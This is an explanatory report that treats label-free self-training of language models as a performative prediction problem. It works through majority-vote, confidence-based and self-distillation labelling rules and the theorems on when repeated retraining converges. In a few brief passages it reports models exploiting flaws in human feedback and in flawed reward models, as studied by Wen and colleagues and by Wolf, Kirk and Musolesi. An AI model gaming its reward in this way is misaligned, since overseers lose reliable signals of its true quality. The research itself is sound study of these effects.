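# Training on self-generated labels as a performative prediction problem

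## What are performative prediction and label-free self-training?

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about models that change the data they are later trained and evaluated on. Label-free self-training is a family of methods in which a model generates its own training labels, without correct answers from people. The two are connected because updating a model that labels its own data also changes the labels it trains on next.

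### Predictions that change their target

In ordinary supervised learning a developer has examples z = (x, y), where x stands for the features of a case and y for its outcome. The examples come from some distribution D. A model with parameters θ turns x into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how bad that prediction is. Training means looking for the θ with the lowest expected loss on D, a quantity called the risk:

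Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

The assumption that the distribution D does not depend on θ is safe for handwritten digits, because classifying a digit does not change its shape. It fails once people act on the predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, gives the example of a bank. The bank's model estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model then underestimates the risk of the customers it marked as risky. Customers may also change their payment habits to get a better score, which breaks the correlations that the model learned from old records.

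A prediction can also make itself wrong. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a side road can send enough drivers there to jam it. Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and when the help works, the predictions turn out to be wrong.

The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something instead of describing something, such as "I apologize". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so defeats itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the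 outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication.

### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. The same model always induces the same distribution, whichever models came before it.

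A developer can now judge a model on the data that it brings about. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on its own induced distribution:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that. The usual practical response is to ignore the second appearance and retrain. The developer puts a model in use, collects the data that follow, fits a new model to them and repeats. In its idealized form, where each fit is exact, this is repeated risk minimization (RRM):

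θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

A performatively stable point, θₚₛ, is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged, meaning that it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₚₛ)) over all θ. A performatively optimal point, θₚₒ, minimizes the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), over all θ. Neither property implies the other.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer collects data under the current model, fits the best model to those data and checks whether it outperforms the current one. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself induce, and data collected under one model do not contain that information. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never provide evidence against the model, even when a better one exists.

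### A coin that responds to its forecaster

In a small example from Perdomo and colleagues, the ordinary solution, the stable point and the optimum all differ. A feature x equals +1 or −1. The forecaster assigns heads (y = 1) a probability of ½ + θx, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ sets how much the feature alone shifts the coin's probability, and ε sets how much the forecast shifts it further. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, (y − ½ − θx)². Let μ = ε = 0.2.

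Perdomo and colleagues give formulas for all three answers, and a short calculation shows where they come from. Since (y − ½)² is always ¼ and x² is always 1, expanding the square gives the expected loss of a model θ on the coin that another model φ induces:

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = ¼ − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ².

A forecaster who doesn't know about the feedback effectively sets ε to zero and gets θ = μ = 0.2. To find the stable point, we hold φ fixed and minimize over θ, which gives θ = μ + εφ. At the stable point, θ must equal the φ that produced the data, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. To find the optimum, we set φ equal to θ before minimizing. The loss becomes ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

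| | Ordinary solution | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Predicted chance of heads when x = +1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Actual chance with this model in use | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| θ after one refit | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Performative risk | 0.194 | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The ordinary solution underestimates the coin's bias because it ignores how the forecast increases that bias. At the stable point, the forecast matches the true chance for the coin it helps to produce, so refitting changes nothing. The optimum overstates the chance, predicting 0.83 when the true chance is 0.77. It still has the lowest loss of the three, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

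Hardt and Mendler-Dünner account for this by splitting performative risk into learning, which means fitting the current data well, and steering, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster moves from the stable point to the optimum. Before the coin responds, the loss rises from 0.188 to 0.194, so the move is a mistake in terms of learning. The coin then shifts, and the loss drops to 0.183. Refitting never finds this gain because each refit treats the data as fixed.

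Low performative risk therefore doesn't prove that the outcome is good. In principle, a bank could lower its performative risk by charging doubtful borrowers so much that nearly all of them default, because their defaults would then be easy to predict.

### Why train without human labels

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) applies the same framework to language models that learn from model-generated text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and generates text by drawing one token at a time. After a first stage of training on large amounts of text, developers usually teach the model particular tasks using human-written answers, human ratings, or programs that check the result.

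All of these are costly. Mathematics needs experts to write out solutions, and code needs test suites and somewhere to run them (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*). *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the supply of good supervision for coding "a binding constraint".

More money would not solve the whole problem, because human labels are poor on some tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, warn that models can copy mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback. They asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for a model given correct labels to learn from. Wen and colleagues chose this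 task because models are far better at it than people, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. Developers expect to encounter more such tasks as models improve.

The practice has also gone beyond small trials. Wen and colleagues had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model label 5,000 pairs of responses, searching for labels that could each be predicted from the others. They trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on those labels and used it to train an assistant, which scored about as well on average as a counterpart trained with human labels.

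### Pseudo-labels in classification

A self-generated label, or pseudo-label, is a training target produced by the model being trained. A labelling rule turns the model's outputs into these labels, and the methods below differ mainly in that rule. The developer cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss against correct or intended labels, but the self-training loop never measures it.

Self-training of this kind goes back at least to the 1990s. In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) credit Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) with bringing it to deep learning for images. Lee trained a network on handwritten digits, using 100 to 3,000 labelled images and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. Each training step used 32 labelled and 256 unlabelled images. For each unlabelled image, the network scored each of the ten digits, and the highest-scoring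 digit became the label. If "seven" scored 0.6 and "one" scored 0.3, the update treated the image as if it were certainly a seven. The labels were recomputed at every step with the updated network.

Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first, then slowly increased their weight, so that the network would be reasonably accurate before its own guesses had much effect on training. Lee also used the true labels throughout, so the method was only partly self-training. The language-model methods drop the true labels altogether.

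Lee also argued that training on pseudo-labels amounts to minimizing entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A target of one for the top class and zero for the others pushes the network towards confident predictions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the confidence rewards used to train today's language models back to this idea.

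### Rewards from agreement and from confidence

Many recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a rule gives each answer a numerical reward, and the update makes answers with higher rewards more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the variant that most of these papers use, an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for its group of answers to the same question, and less likely if it is below. The reward normally depends on a known correct answer, so label-free methods have to base it on something else.

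The majority-vote reward takes its label from agreement among samples. In one training step, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question and uses the most frequent final answer as the label. If 28 samples end in 42, another 20 end in 36, and the remaining 16 are scattered, the label is 42. *TTRL* keeps 32 of the samples for the update and gives each a reward of 1 if it ends in 42 and 0 otherwise. If 14 of the 32 end in 42, the average reward is 0.44, so those 14 become more likely and the other 18 less likely, whether or not 42 is correct. Zhao and colleagues observe that "majority" is a loose word here, because the winning answer needs only more votes than any other.

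Voting requires final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits arithmetic but not essays. Confidence rewards avoid this limitation by scoring the model's own probabilities as it writes. Zhao and colleagues use a score called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the tokens of an answer. Each update uses 128 problems, with seven candidate solutions per problem. Solutions with higher self-certainty than the average for their problem become more likely. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

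Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy directly:

reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and H(pₜ) is the entropy of the model's distribution at token t. A token on which the model is split evenly between two options contributes an entropy of 0.69, and one on which it is split 90 to 10 contributes 0.33. The training step is otherwise the same: sample a group of answers, score them, and shift probability to those with lower entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam, who can consult nothing except a sense of how sure each answer feels. They grant that feeling sure does not make an answer correct. The method relies on the two going together often enough.

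### Self-distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In self-distillation, the same model is both. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest version on code. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, threw out only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest as if they were correct, without running any of the programs. The samples differed somewhat from the model's ordinary output because the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and excluded unlikely tokens.

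In other versions, the teacher receives extra text. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes one such training step. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, which has the same parameters, receives the prompt and a cue, which can be an instruction, a comment on the answer, or a single word such as "Excellent". At each token of the student's answer, the update moves the student's next-token distribution towards the teacher's, so the model learns to behave as though the cue were present. This is the on-policy form. In the off-policy form, the teacher writes the answer and the student learns to reproduce it.

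Whether such training counts as label-free depends on what the cue is made from. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher's cue is the reference solution to the problem, so the training uses correct answers. The method in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) builds the cue from unlabelled data alone.

Developers must also decide whether and how to update the teacher as the student changes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three options: freeze the teacher, periodically replace it with a copy of the student, or set its parameters to a moving average of the student's past parameters. With the last two options, each change in the student eventually changes the targets it trains on.

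## How does self-training fit the performative prediction framework?

In the bank example, a model changes its future data because borrowers react to it. In self-training, the labelling rule takes the borrowers' place.

### From model outputs to a distribution map

The trainer starts with a fixed pool of prompts, such as mathematics questions without answers. Let P(x) be their distribution. The model with parameters θ gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability, πθ(y | x). The labelling rule turns these probabilities into a label distribution, qθ(y | x), which is the chance that prompt x receives y as its training label. The distribution map follows directly:

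D(θ): draw x from P(x), then draw y from qθ(y | x).

Only the second draw depends on θ. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses the same construction for linear classifiers, pairing a distribution of unlabelled inputs with the labels the current classifier gives them.

The trainer then fits the next model to these pairs, usually with the log loss, −log π(y | x). Hardt notes that this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training data in every context. A full refit of a sufficiently flexible model therefore copies the label distribution:

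πₜ₊₁(y | x) = qₜ(y | x),

where qₜ is the label distribution that the model at round t produces. This means that we can work out the effect of a full refit from the labelling rule alone.

### Five labelling rules

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B is correct. The table shows the model's probabilities after one full refit under each of five rules.

| Labelling rule | A | B | C |
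|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Majority vote among three samples | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Confidence filter with a threshold of 0.6 | no label | no label | no label |
| Teacher given a cue that counts against A | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Sampled answers mixed with 20% correct labels | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

When the labels are sampled directly from the model, qθ(y | x) = πθ(y | x), so refitting returns the same model. If the trainer changes the sampling temperature, as Zhang and colleagues did for code, the labels follow a reshaped version of the model's distribution, and refitting changes the model.

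**Majority vote.** Here qθ(y | x) is the probability that y is the most frequent answer among k samples. With three samples, A gets at least two votes half the time. Each answer gets one vote in another 18% of cases, and if the rule breaks ties at random, A wins a third of those, for a total of 56%. With 64 samples, the number *TTRL* uses for its vote, A wins more than 95% of the time.

**Confidence filtering** labels a prompt with the model's top answer, but only if that answer's probability reaches a threshold. *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) describes an image classifier trained this way, and *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) adds such a threshold to Lee's method. The pool of prompts stays fixed, but the prompts that pass the filter change with θ, so D(θ) must draw x from those prompts instead of from P(x). In the example, the top answer's probability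 is below the 0.6 threshold, so the filter drops the prompt from the training data. The next model's answer to it will depend on what that model learns from other prompts.

Lending is a close parallel, since a bank never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation, in which retraining uses only the accepted part of D(θ).

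**A teacher with a cue.** If c is the cue, then qθ(y | x) = πθ(y | x, c). When the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

πθ(y | x, c) ∝ πθ(y | x) · πθ(c | x, y).

The cue therefore reweights the model's existing answers by how well each fits it. In the table, the cue fits A half as well as it fits B or C, which is enough to put B ahead. A misleading cue would shift the labels in the wrong direction just as easily. This formula describes the off-policy form, where the teacher writes the answer. In the on-policy form, x is the prompt plus the student's text so far, so the distribution of x also changes with the student.

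**A mixture with outside data.** If a share λ of the labels comes from the model and the rest from a fixed source P*, then

qθ(y | x) = λ πθ(y | x) + (1 − λ) P*(y | x).

The table uses λ = 0.8 and a source that always gives B. Any of the other rules can replace πθ in this formula. Lee's schedule for weighting pseudo-labels amounts to raising λ during training.

A trainer can also remove the feedback entirely by having a frozen model produce all the labels. D(θ) is then the same for every θ, and Perdomo and colleagues note that the stable point, the optimum and the ordinary solution coincide. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tests this by using stored majority-vote labels from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B model for reinforcement learning. Training was much more stable than with labels from the changing model, and performance was comparable. The comparison covers only one base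 model, and frozen labels keep whatever mistakes the original model made.

### Full refits and single updates

RRM fits the model completely before generating new data. Self-distillation on a stored set of samples comes close to one round of it, because the trainer generates the whole dataset first and then fine-tunes on it. Reinforcement learning usually generates new answers for every batch and makes only a small update. This is closer to repeated gradient descent, which Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, write as

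θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where α is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The gradient takes into account how the parameters affect the loss on the current data, but not how they affect the data.

The majority-vote reward has the same structure. If ŷ is the majority label for a prompt x, the expected reward is π(ŷ | x), the chance that a sample matches ŷ. Maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing the loss 1 − π(ŷ | x). The update treats ŷ as fixed, although the majority label may change under the new model. GRPO does not exactly match repeated gradient descent, because it uses small random batches and compares rewards within each group. Hardt also analyses a noisy version of repeated gradient descent, "Greedy Deploy", which updates the model on one example at a time and deploys it after each update.

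The result of a refit depends on the loss as well as the labels. With the log loss, a full refit to three-sample votes stops when A has a probability of 0.56. A full refit to the majority-vote reward would raise that probability to 1, because always giving the most likely winner earns the most reward. Small updates move toward 1 gradually, and the labels can change along the way.

Confidence rewards involve no label, so we can let each data point consist of a prompt, a sampled answer and the reward that the current model gave that answer. D(θ) is then a distribution over these triples, and both the answers and the rewards depend on θ.

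*Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) treats self-training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. The student is the leader, and the follower is the teacher, whose parameters partly track the student's. The student's gradient therefore includes how its own change will alter the teacher's labels, an effect that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering and that ordinary updates leave out. This gradient requires soft labels, meaning full probability distributions, because a hard label jumps from one class to another.

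### Where the fit is close

In most of these methods, only the labels change. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this special case outcome performativity, which also requires that the change in a label depend only on the model's prediction for that same case. Schools satisfy this condition only roughly, because help for one pupil can leave less for another. Sampling and voting satisfy it exactly, because the label for a prompt depends only on the model's answers to that prompt. The method of Wen and colleagues does not satisfy it, because it chooses labels by how well they predict one another.

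Self-training also makes the distribution map far easier to study. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the decision-maker generally does not know the map. A bank can learn how borrowers respond to a model only by using it, and may have to wait years for defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map from real deployments, so experiments on performative prediction rely on simulated responses. In self-training, the labelling rule is a program, so the trainer can draw data from D(θ) for any model, including one that will never be used, by generating some answers.

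Self-training also more easily meets the assumption that the same model always induces the same distribution. A labelling rule satisfies it as long as the prompts, the cue and the sampling settings stay fixed, whereas people can break it by learning or changing their habits.

### Where the fit strains

The largest mismatch is that the performative risk in self-training measures how well the model fits its own labels, while users need correct answers. With sampled labels and the log loss, this risk is the average entropy of the model's answers, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a performative risk of zero. In lending, the performative risk measures errors on real outcomes, even if the bank helped to cause them.

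Suppose training moves the example model from 50% A, 30% B and 20% C to 90% A and 5% each for B and C. Its performative risk falls from 1.03 to 0.39, but its true risk, −log π(B | x), rises from 1.20 to 3.00. The trainer can detect the increase only by measuring true risk on questions with trusted answers.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested four self-training strategies that used only a base model and unlabelled prompts. The strategies consistently improved on the base model, but the gains levelled off and generally fell short of those from training with correct supervision. The exception was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which nearly closed the gap when it repeatedly criticized and revised its answers.

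RRM also assumes that each fit finds the best model for the current data, regardless of where training starts. But language-model training usually continues from the current weights and stops early, so two models trained on the same labels can end up different. A self-training loop may also stop changing because small updates no longer help, but the model is not performatively stable in the strict sense if a distant set of parameters would fit the same labels better.

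The starting weights can matter in practice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward often failed to recover when training continued from their latest weights, and that restarting each round from an earlier checkpoint was more reliable.

The labels can also depend on earlier versions of the student, as when the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's past parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, stateful performative prediction, in which the next distribution depends on both the current model and the previous distribution. Hardt shows that a growing pool of old samples adds no state beyond the current model if every refit is exact and every batch has the same mix of contexts, because the current model then already matches the pool.

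Finally, a small change in the model can change many labels at once. The convergence results of Perdomo and colleagues require a small change in θ to have only a small effect on D(θ). Suppose a model gives one answer 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, and each label is decided by a vote among a huge number of samples. A tiny update can reverse the order and flip nearly every label for that prompt. Labels change more gradually when the vote uses fewer samples or when each label comes from a single sample.

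### Who has drawn the link

Wolf and colleagues connected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to performative prediction in a short appendix. They treat the reward model as the performative model. Training a language model against it changes the answers that the next reward model learns to judge, and a reward model would be stable if retraining left it unchanged. They warn that small changes in the reward model can greatly change the resulting language model, so the standard convergence theorem generally doesn't apply. The appendix proves no new theorem. Its preferences come from a separate, larger model that stands in for human judges, so the setting isn't label-free.

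Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the link between self-training and performative prediction on language models in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They call the loop "performative" because the model affects the mix of prompts it is later trained on. If a model serves one group of users badly, those users leave, and later training data contain fewer of their prompts. The researchers simulated this by lowering the group's share of prompts by a set amount each round, and found that one kind of bias grew while another shrank. Their comparison condition, which reuses the same prompts, is closer to label-free self-training.

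Hardt's July 2026 analysis is the closest to the maps above. He studies a language model retrained on a mixture of real text and its own output, and proves under what conditions the real text determines where the loop settles. He covers sampled text, but not majority votes, confidence filters or teachers with cues.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (October 2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues review performative prediction alongside research on models trained on their own output. They observe that earlier work on performative prediction dealt mainly with models that classify or predict rather than generate. In their model, users choose among generated samples and the chosen samples become training data, so human choice serves as the labelling rule.

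In November, Gao and colleagues explicitly applied the framework to what they call self-evolving language models. They froze the language model and trained only a small router, which sends each question to a fast or slow answering mode. The router's choices determine which answers the system samples, and the mode that produced the best of five answers becomes the next training label. The feedback was mild, since near the stable point a small change in the router in use changed the next fitted router by at most about 7% as much. The score that picks the best answer includes whether it is correct, so this experiment also relies on outside data.

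None of these papers applies the framework to label-free training with majority votes, confidence rewards or cued teachers. This report derives the maps for those methods from the definitions in a few steps, and it combines two bodies of research by treating the methods as performative prediction. Theorems from performative prediction apply to a training loop only if it meets their assumptions.

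## When does repeated retraining converge, and how good is the result?

Whether retraining converges depends on how much a change in the model shifts the data and how much that shift changes the next model. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this as a theorem about three measurable quantities, and most later convergence results adapt it.

### Sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity

The first condition concerns the distribution map. It must be ε-sensitive, which means that for any two models θ and θ′,

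W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two parameter vectors. On the left, W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

For the coin that responds to its forecaster, with μ = ε = 0.2, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the chance of heads from 0.74 to 0.76 when x = +1 and lowers it from 0.26 to 0.24 when x = −1. Either way, 2% of the probability moves between tails (0) and heads (1), a distance of one, so W₁ is 0.02. That is 0.2 times the change in θ, so the coin's sensitivity equals the ε in its formula. For text, we have to choose how to measure the distance between two answers. The simplest choice is to set the distance between any two different answers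 to one, which makes W₁ the smallest share of labels that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

The other two conditions concern the loss. It must be β-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters and by at most β per unit change in the data point. It must also be γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)θ². The gradient at distance d from the minimum therefore has magnitude at least γd, so when γ is large, the loss rises steeply as θ moves away from the best model. For the coin's squared error, β and γ are both 2.

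### The theorem and its proof

Let G(θ) be the model that a full refit produces from the data that θ induces. Under the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and RRM converges from any starting point to a unique performatively stable point.

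In the coin example, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by a factor of 0.2. Starting from the ordinary solution, the refits give 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and the distance to the stable point at 0.25 falls from 0.05 to 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004. Convergence is much slower when the factor is close to 1. Cutting the distance a thousandfold takes 5 rounds at a factor of 0.2, 10 at 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99.

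The proof compares two gradients. Let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the refits from two different models, and suppose that both lie inside the allowed range of parameters. (Perdomo and colleagues also cover refits that end on its boundary.)

1. On the data that θ′ induces, b is the minimum, so the average gradient at b is zero.
2. Now switch to the data that θ induces, but stay at b. Moving one unit of earth by one unit of distance changes the average gradient by at most β, so the whole switch changes it by at most β·W₁, which is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
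3. On these new data the minimum is at a. Strong convexity then makes the gradient at b at least γ‖a − b‖.

Together, the last two steps give γ‖a − b‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality.

The rest follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that shrink distances. If the factor is below 1, each update is smaller than the last by at least that factor, so the models converge to a stable point, one that refitting leaves unchanged. This point is unique because refitting would preserve the distance between any two stable points, but the inequality requires that distance to shrink.

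In self-training with sampled labels, a full refit returns the same model, so retraining does not shrink the distance between models and the theorem does not guarantee convergence. The condition is easier to meet when some of the data do not depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the model influences only a share λ of the data, the contraction factor falls to λεβ/γ.

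### What goes wrong without each condition

If a small change in the model can make the data jump, a stable point may not exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model θ between 0 and 1 predicts an outcome under squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. At θ = 1 the outcome is 0, so refitting moves θ to 0. The outcome is then 1, so the next refit moves θ back to 1, and RRM alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The performative optimum is θ = ½, with a risk of ¼, but refitting there moves θ to 0.

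Majority votes over very many samples have a similar jump, except that the labels move towards the model's prediction. Suppose we reverse the example, so that the outcome is 1 when θ is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then converges after one round, to 0 or 1 depending on where it started. Both points are stable, so the theorem's guarantee of a unique stable point also fails.

When no single model is stable, the developer can use a mixture, which is a set of models deployed at random with fixed probabilities. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that, for convex losses, some mixture of finitely many models comes as close to stability as desired, even when the map jumps. In the original example, the developer could deploy a model that predicts ½ half of the time and one that predicts just below ½ the other half. The pooled outcomes are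 then half zeros and half ones, so the best single prediction is ½, and neither model does noticeably worse. Without convexity, even approximately stable mixtures can fail to exist.

Strong convexity is also necessary for convergence, however small the feedback. Perdomo and colleagues use the linear loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome of y = εθ. If the current model is 0.1, the outcome is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1 and the refit moves there. The outcome is then negative, so the next refit moves to 1. The models keep alternating between −1 and 1 for any ε above zero. RRM reaches the stable point at 0 only if it starts there.

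Retraining converges in this example if the developer adds a large enough penalty on large parameters. With (c/2)θ² added to the loss, a refit from θ gives −(εβ/c)θ, so repeated refits approach 0 as long as c is larger than εβ. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for convex losses, a suitable quadratic penalty makes RRM converge to a model whose performative risk is close to the minimum when ε is small.

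The problem matters for language models because the log loss flattens as a model becomes confident. For a question with two possible answers, the loss's curvature with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to one answer. The curvature is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. No positive γ is a lower bound on the curvature for every model, so the theorem needs a penalty or a limit on confidence.

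Smoothness matters for a similar reason. Perdomo and colleagues construct a strongly convex loss with a kink, under which the refits alternate forever between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 when ε = 0.1.

Finally, retraining can fail to converge because the feedback is too strong. For example, with squared-error loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, each refit changes θ to 1 + εθ, and the threshold γ/β for ε is 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches the stable point at 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing, because no stable point exists. With ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining gives 1, 3, 7 and moves away from it.

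These examples show that the condition can't be weakened in general, but particular problems can converge without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. Applicants adjusted three of their ten features to look less risky, and ε set the size of the adjustment. Full refits converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Retraining by single gradient steps also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the condition of the gradient-descent theorem.

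### Gradient steps and finite samples

That theorem covers repeated gradient descent. For learning rates α up to 2/(β + γ), Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to the stable point when

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5αβ)).

With very small steps, the limit approaches γ/(β + γ). When β and γ are equal, this is ½, compared with 1 for full refits. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether gradient descent is less stable or whether their proof set the limit lower than necessary.

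The proof's condition is stricter than necessary in the coin example. The average gradient at θ is 2((1 − ε)θ − μ), so small steps lead to the stable point for any ε below 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows more generally that, for updates on one example at a time, feedback reduces the curvature of the problem from γ to γ − εβ, which stays positive until ε reaches γ/β. Near that limit, the pull towards the stable point is weak.

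The same paper compares greedy deploy, which deploys the model after every update, with "lazy deploy", which makes many updates between deployments and so comes closer to RRM. Greedy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ deployments to bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to δ. Lazy deploy can use far fewer, with almost the same number of examples, if the gaps between deployments grow quickly enough. This reduction matters a lot to a bank that must wait for borrowers to respond, but less in self-training, where a deployment only means generating fresh labels.

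The theorems on full refits assume unlimited data. When each round uses a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit. While the model is more than δ from the stable point, a large enough sample adds no more error than the feedback could, so the contraction factor at most doubles to 2εβ/γ. Once the model is within δ, sampling noise is very unlikely to push it out again.

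The required sample size grows as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. If εδ is 0.1, this expression is 100 for two dimensions and 10 billion for ten. The bound is useless for text, which has far more than ten dimensions.

The growth comes from requiring the sample to resemble the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, which takes very many points in high dimensions. But training only needs a good estimate of the average gradient. For stochastic gradient descent, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restates an earlier result in which the expected squared distance falls in proportion to 1/T after T updates, a rate whose exponent does not depend on m.

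### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not cover it, but the loss is usually convex in the network's predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore assumes that the data depend on the parameters only through the predictions. Self-training meets this assumption exactly when the labelling rule uses only the model's output probabilities.

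They measure the change in the data with the χ² divergence. This takes the squared difference between two probabilities for each possible example, divides it by one of the probabilities, and adds up the results. Their ε, which differs from the Wasserstein one, limits this divergence relative to the average squared change in predictions. Each refit then multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

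√(Cε) · M/γ.

Here M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, γ is now the strong convexity in the predictions, and C bounds how far the model can shift the distribution of inputs. In self-training on a fixed pool of prompts, C is 1 because the inputs never change.

The drawback is a stricter condition on the data. The χ² divergence is infinite if an example has zero probability under the model in the denominator but not under the other. For instance, if a vote among a huge number of samples reverses, a label can go from practically impossible to practically certain. Sampled labels avoid exact zeros, but rare answers can still make the divergence large. An answer whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 can add 0.98 to the divergence, although the prediction changed by less than 0.01. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the milder Wasserstein condition cannot simply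 replace this one, because refits can then alternate forever even when the feedback is weak.

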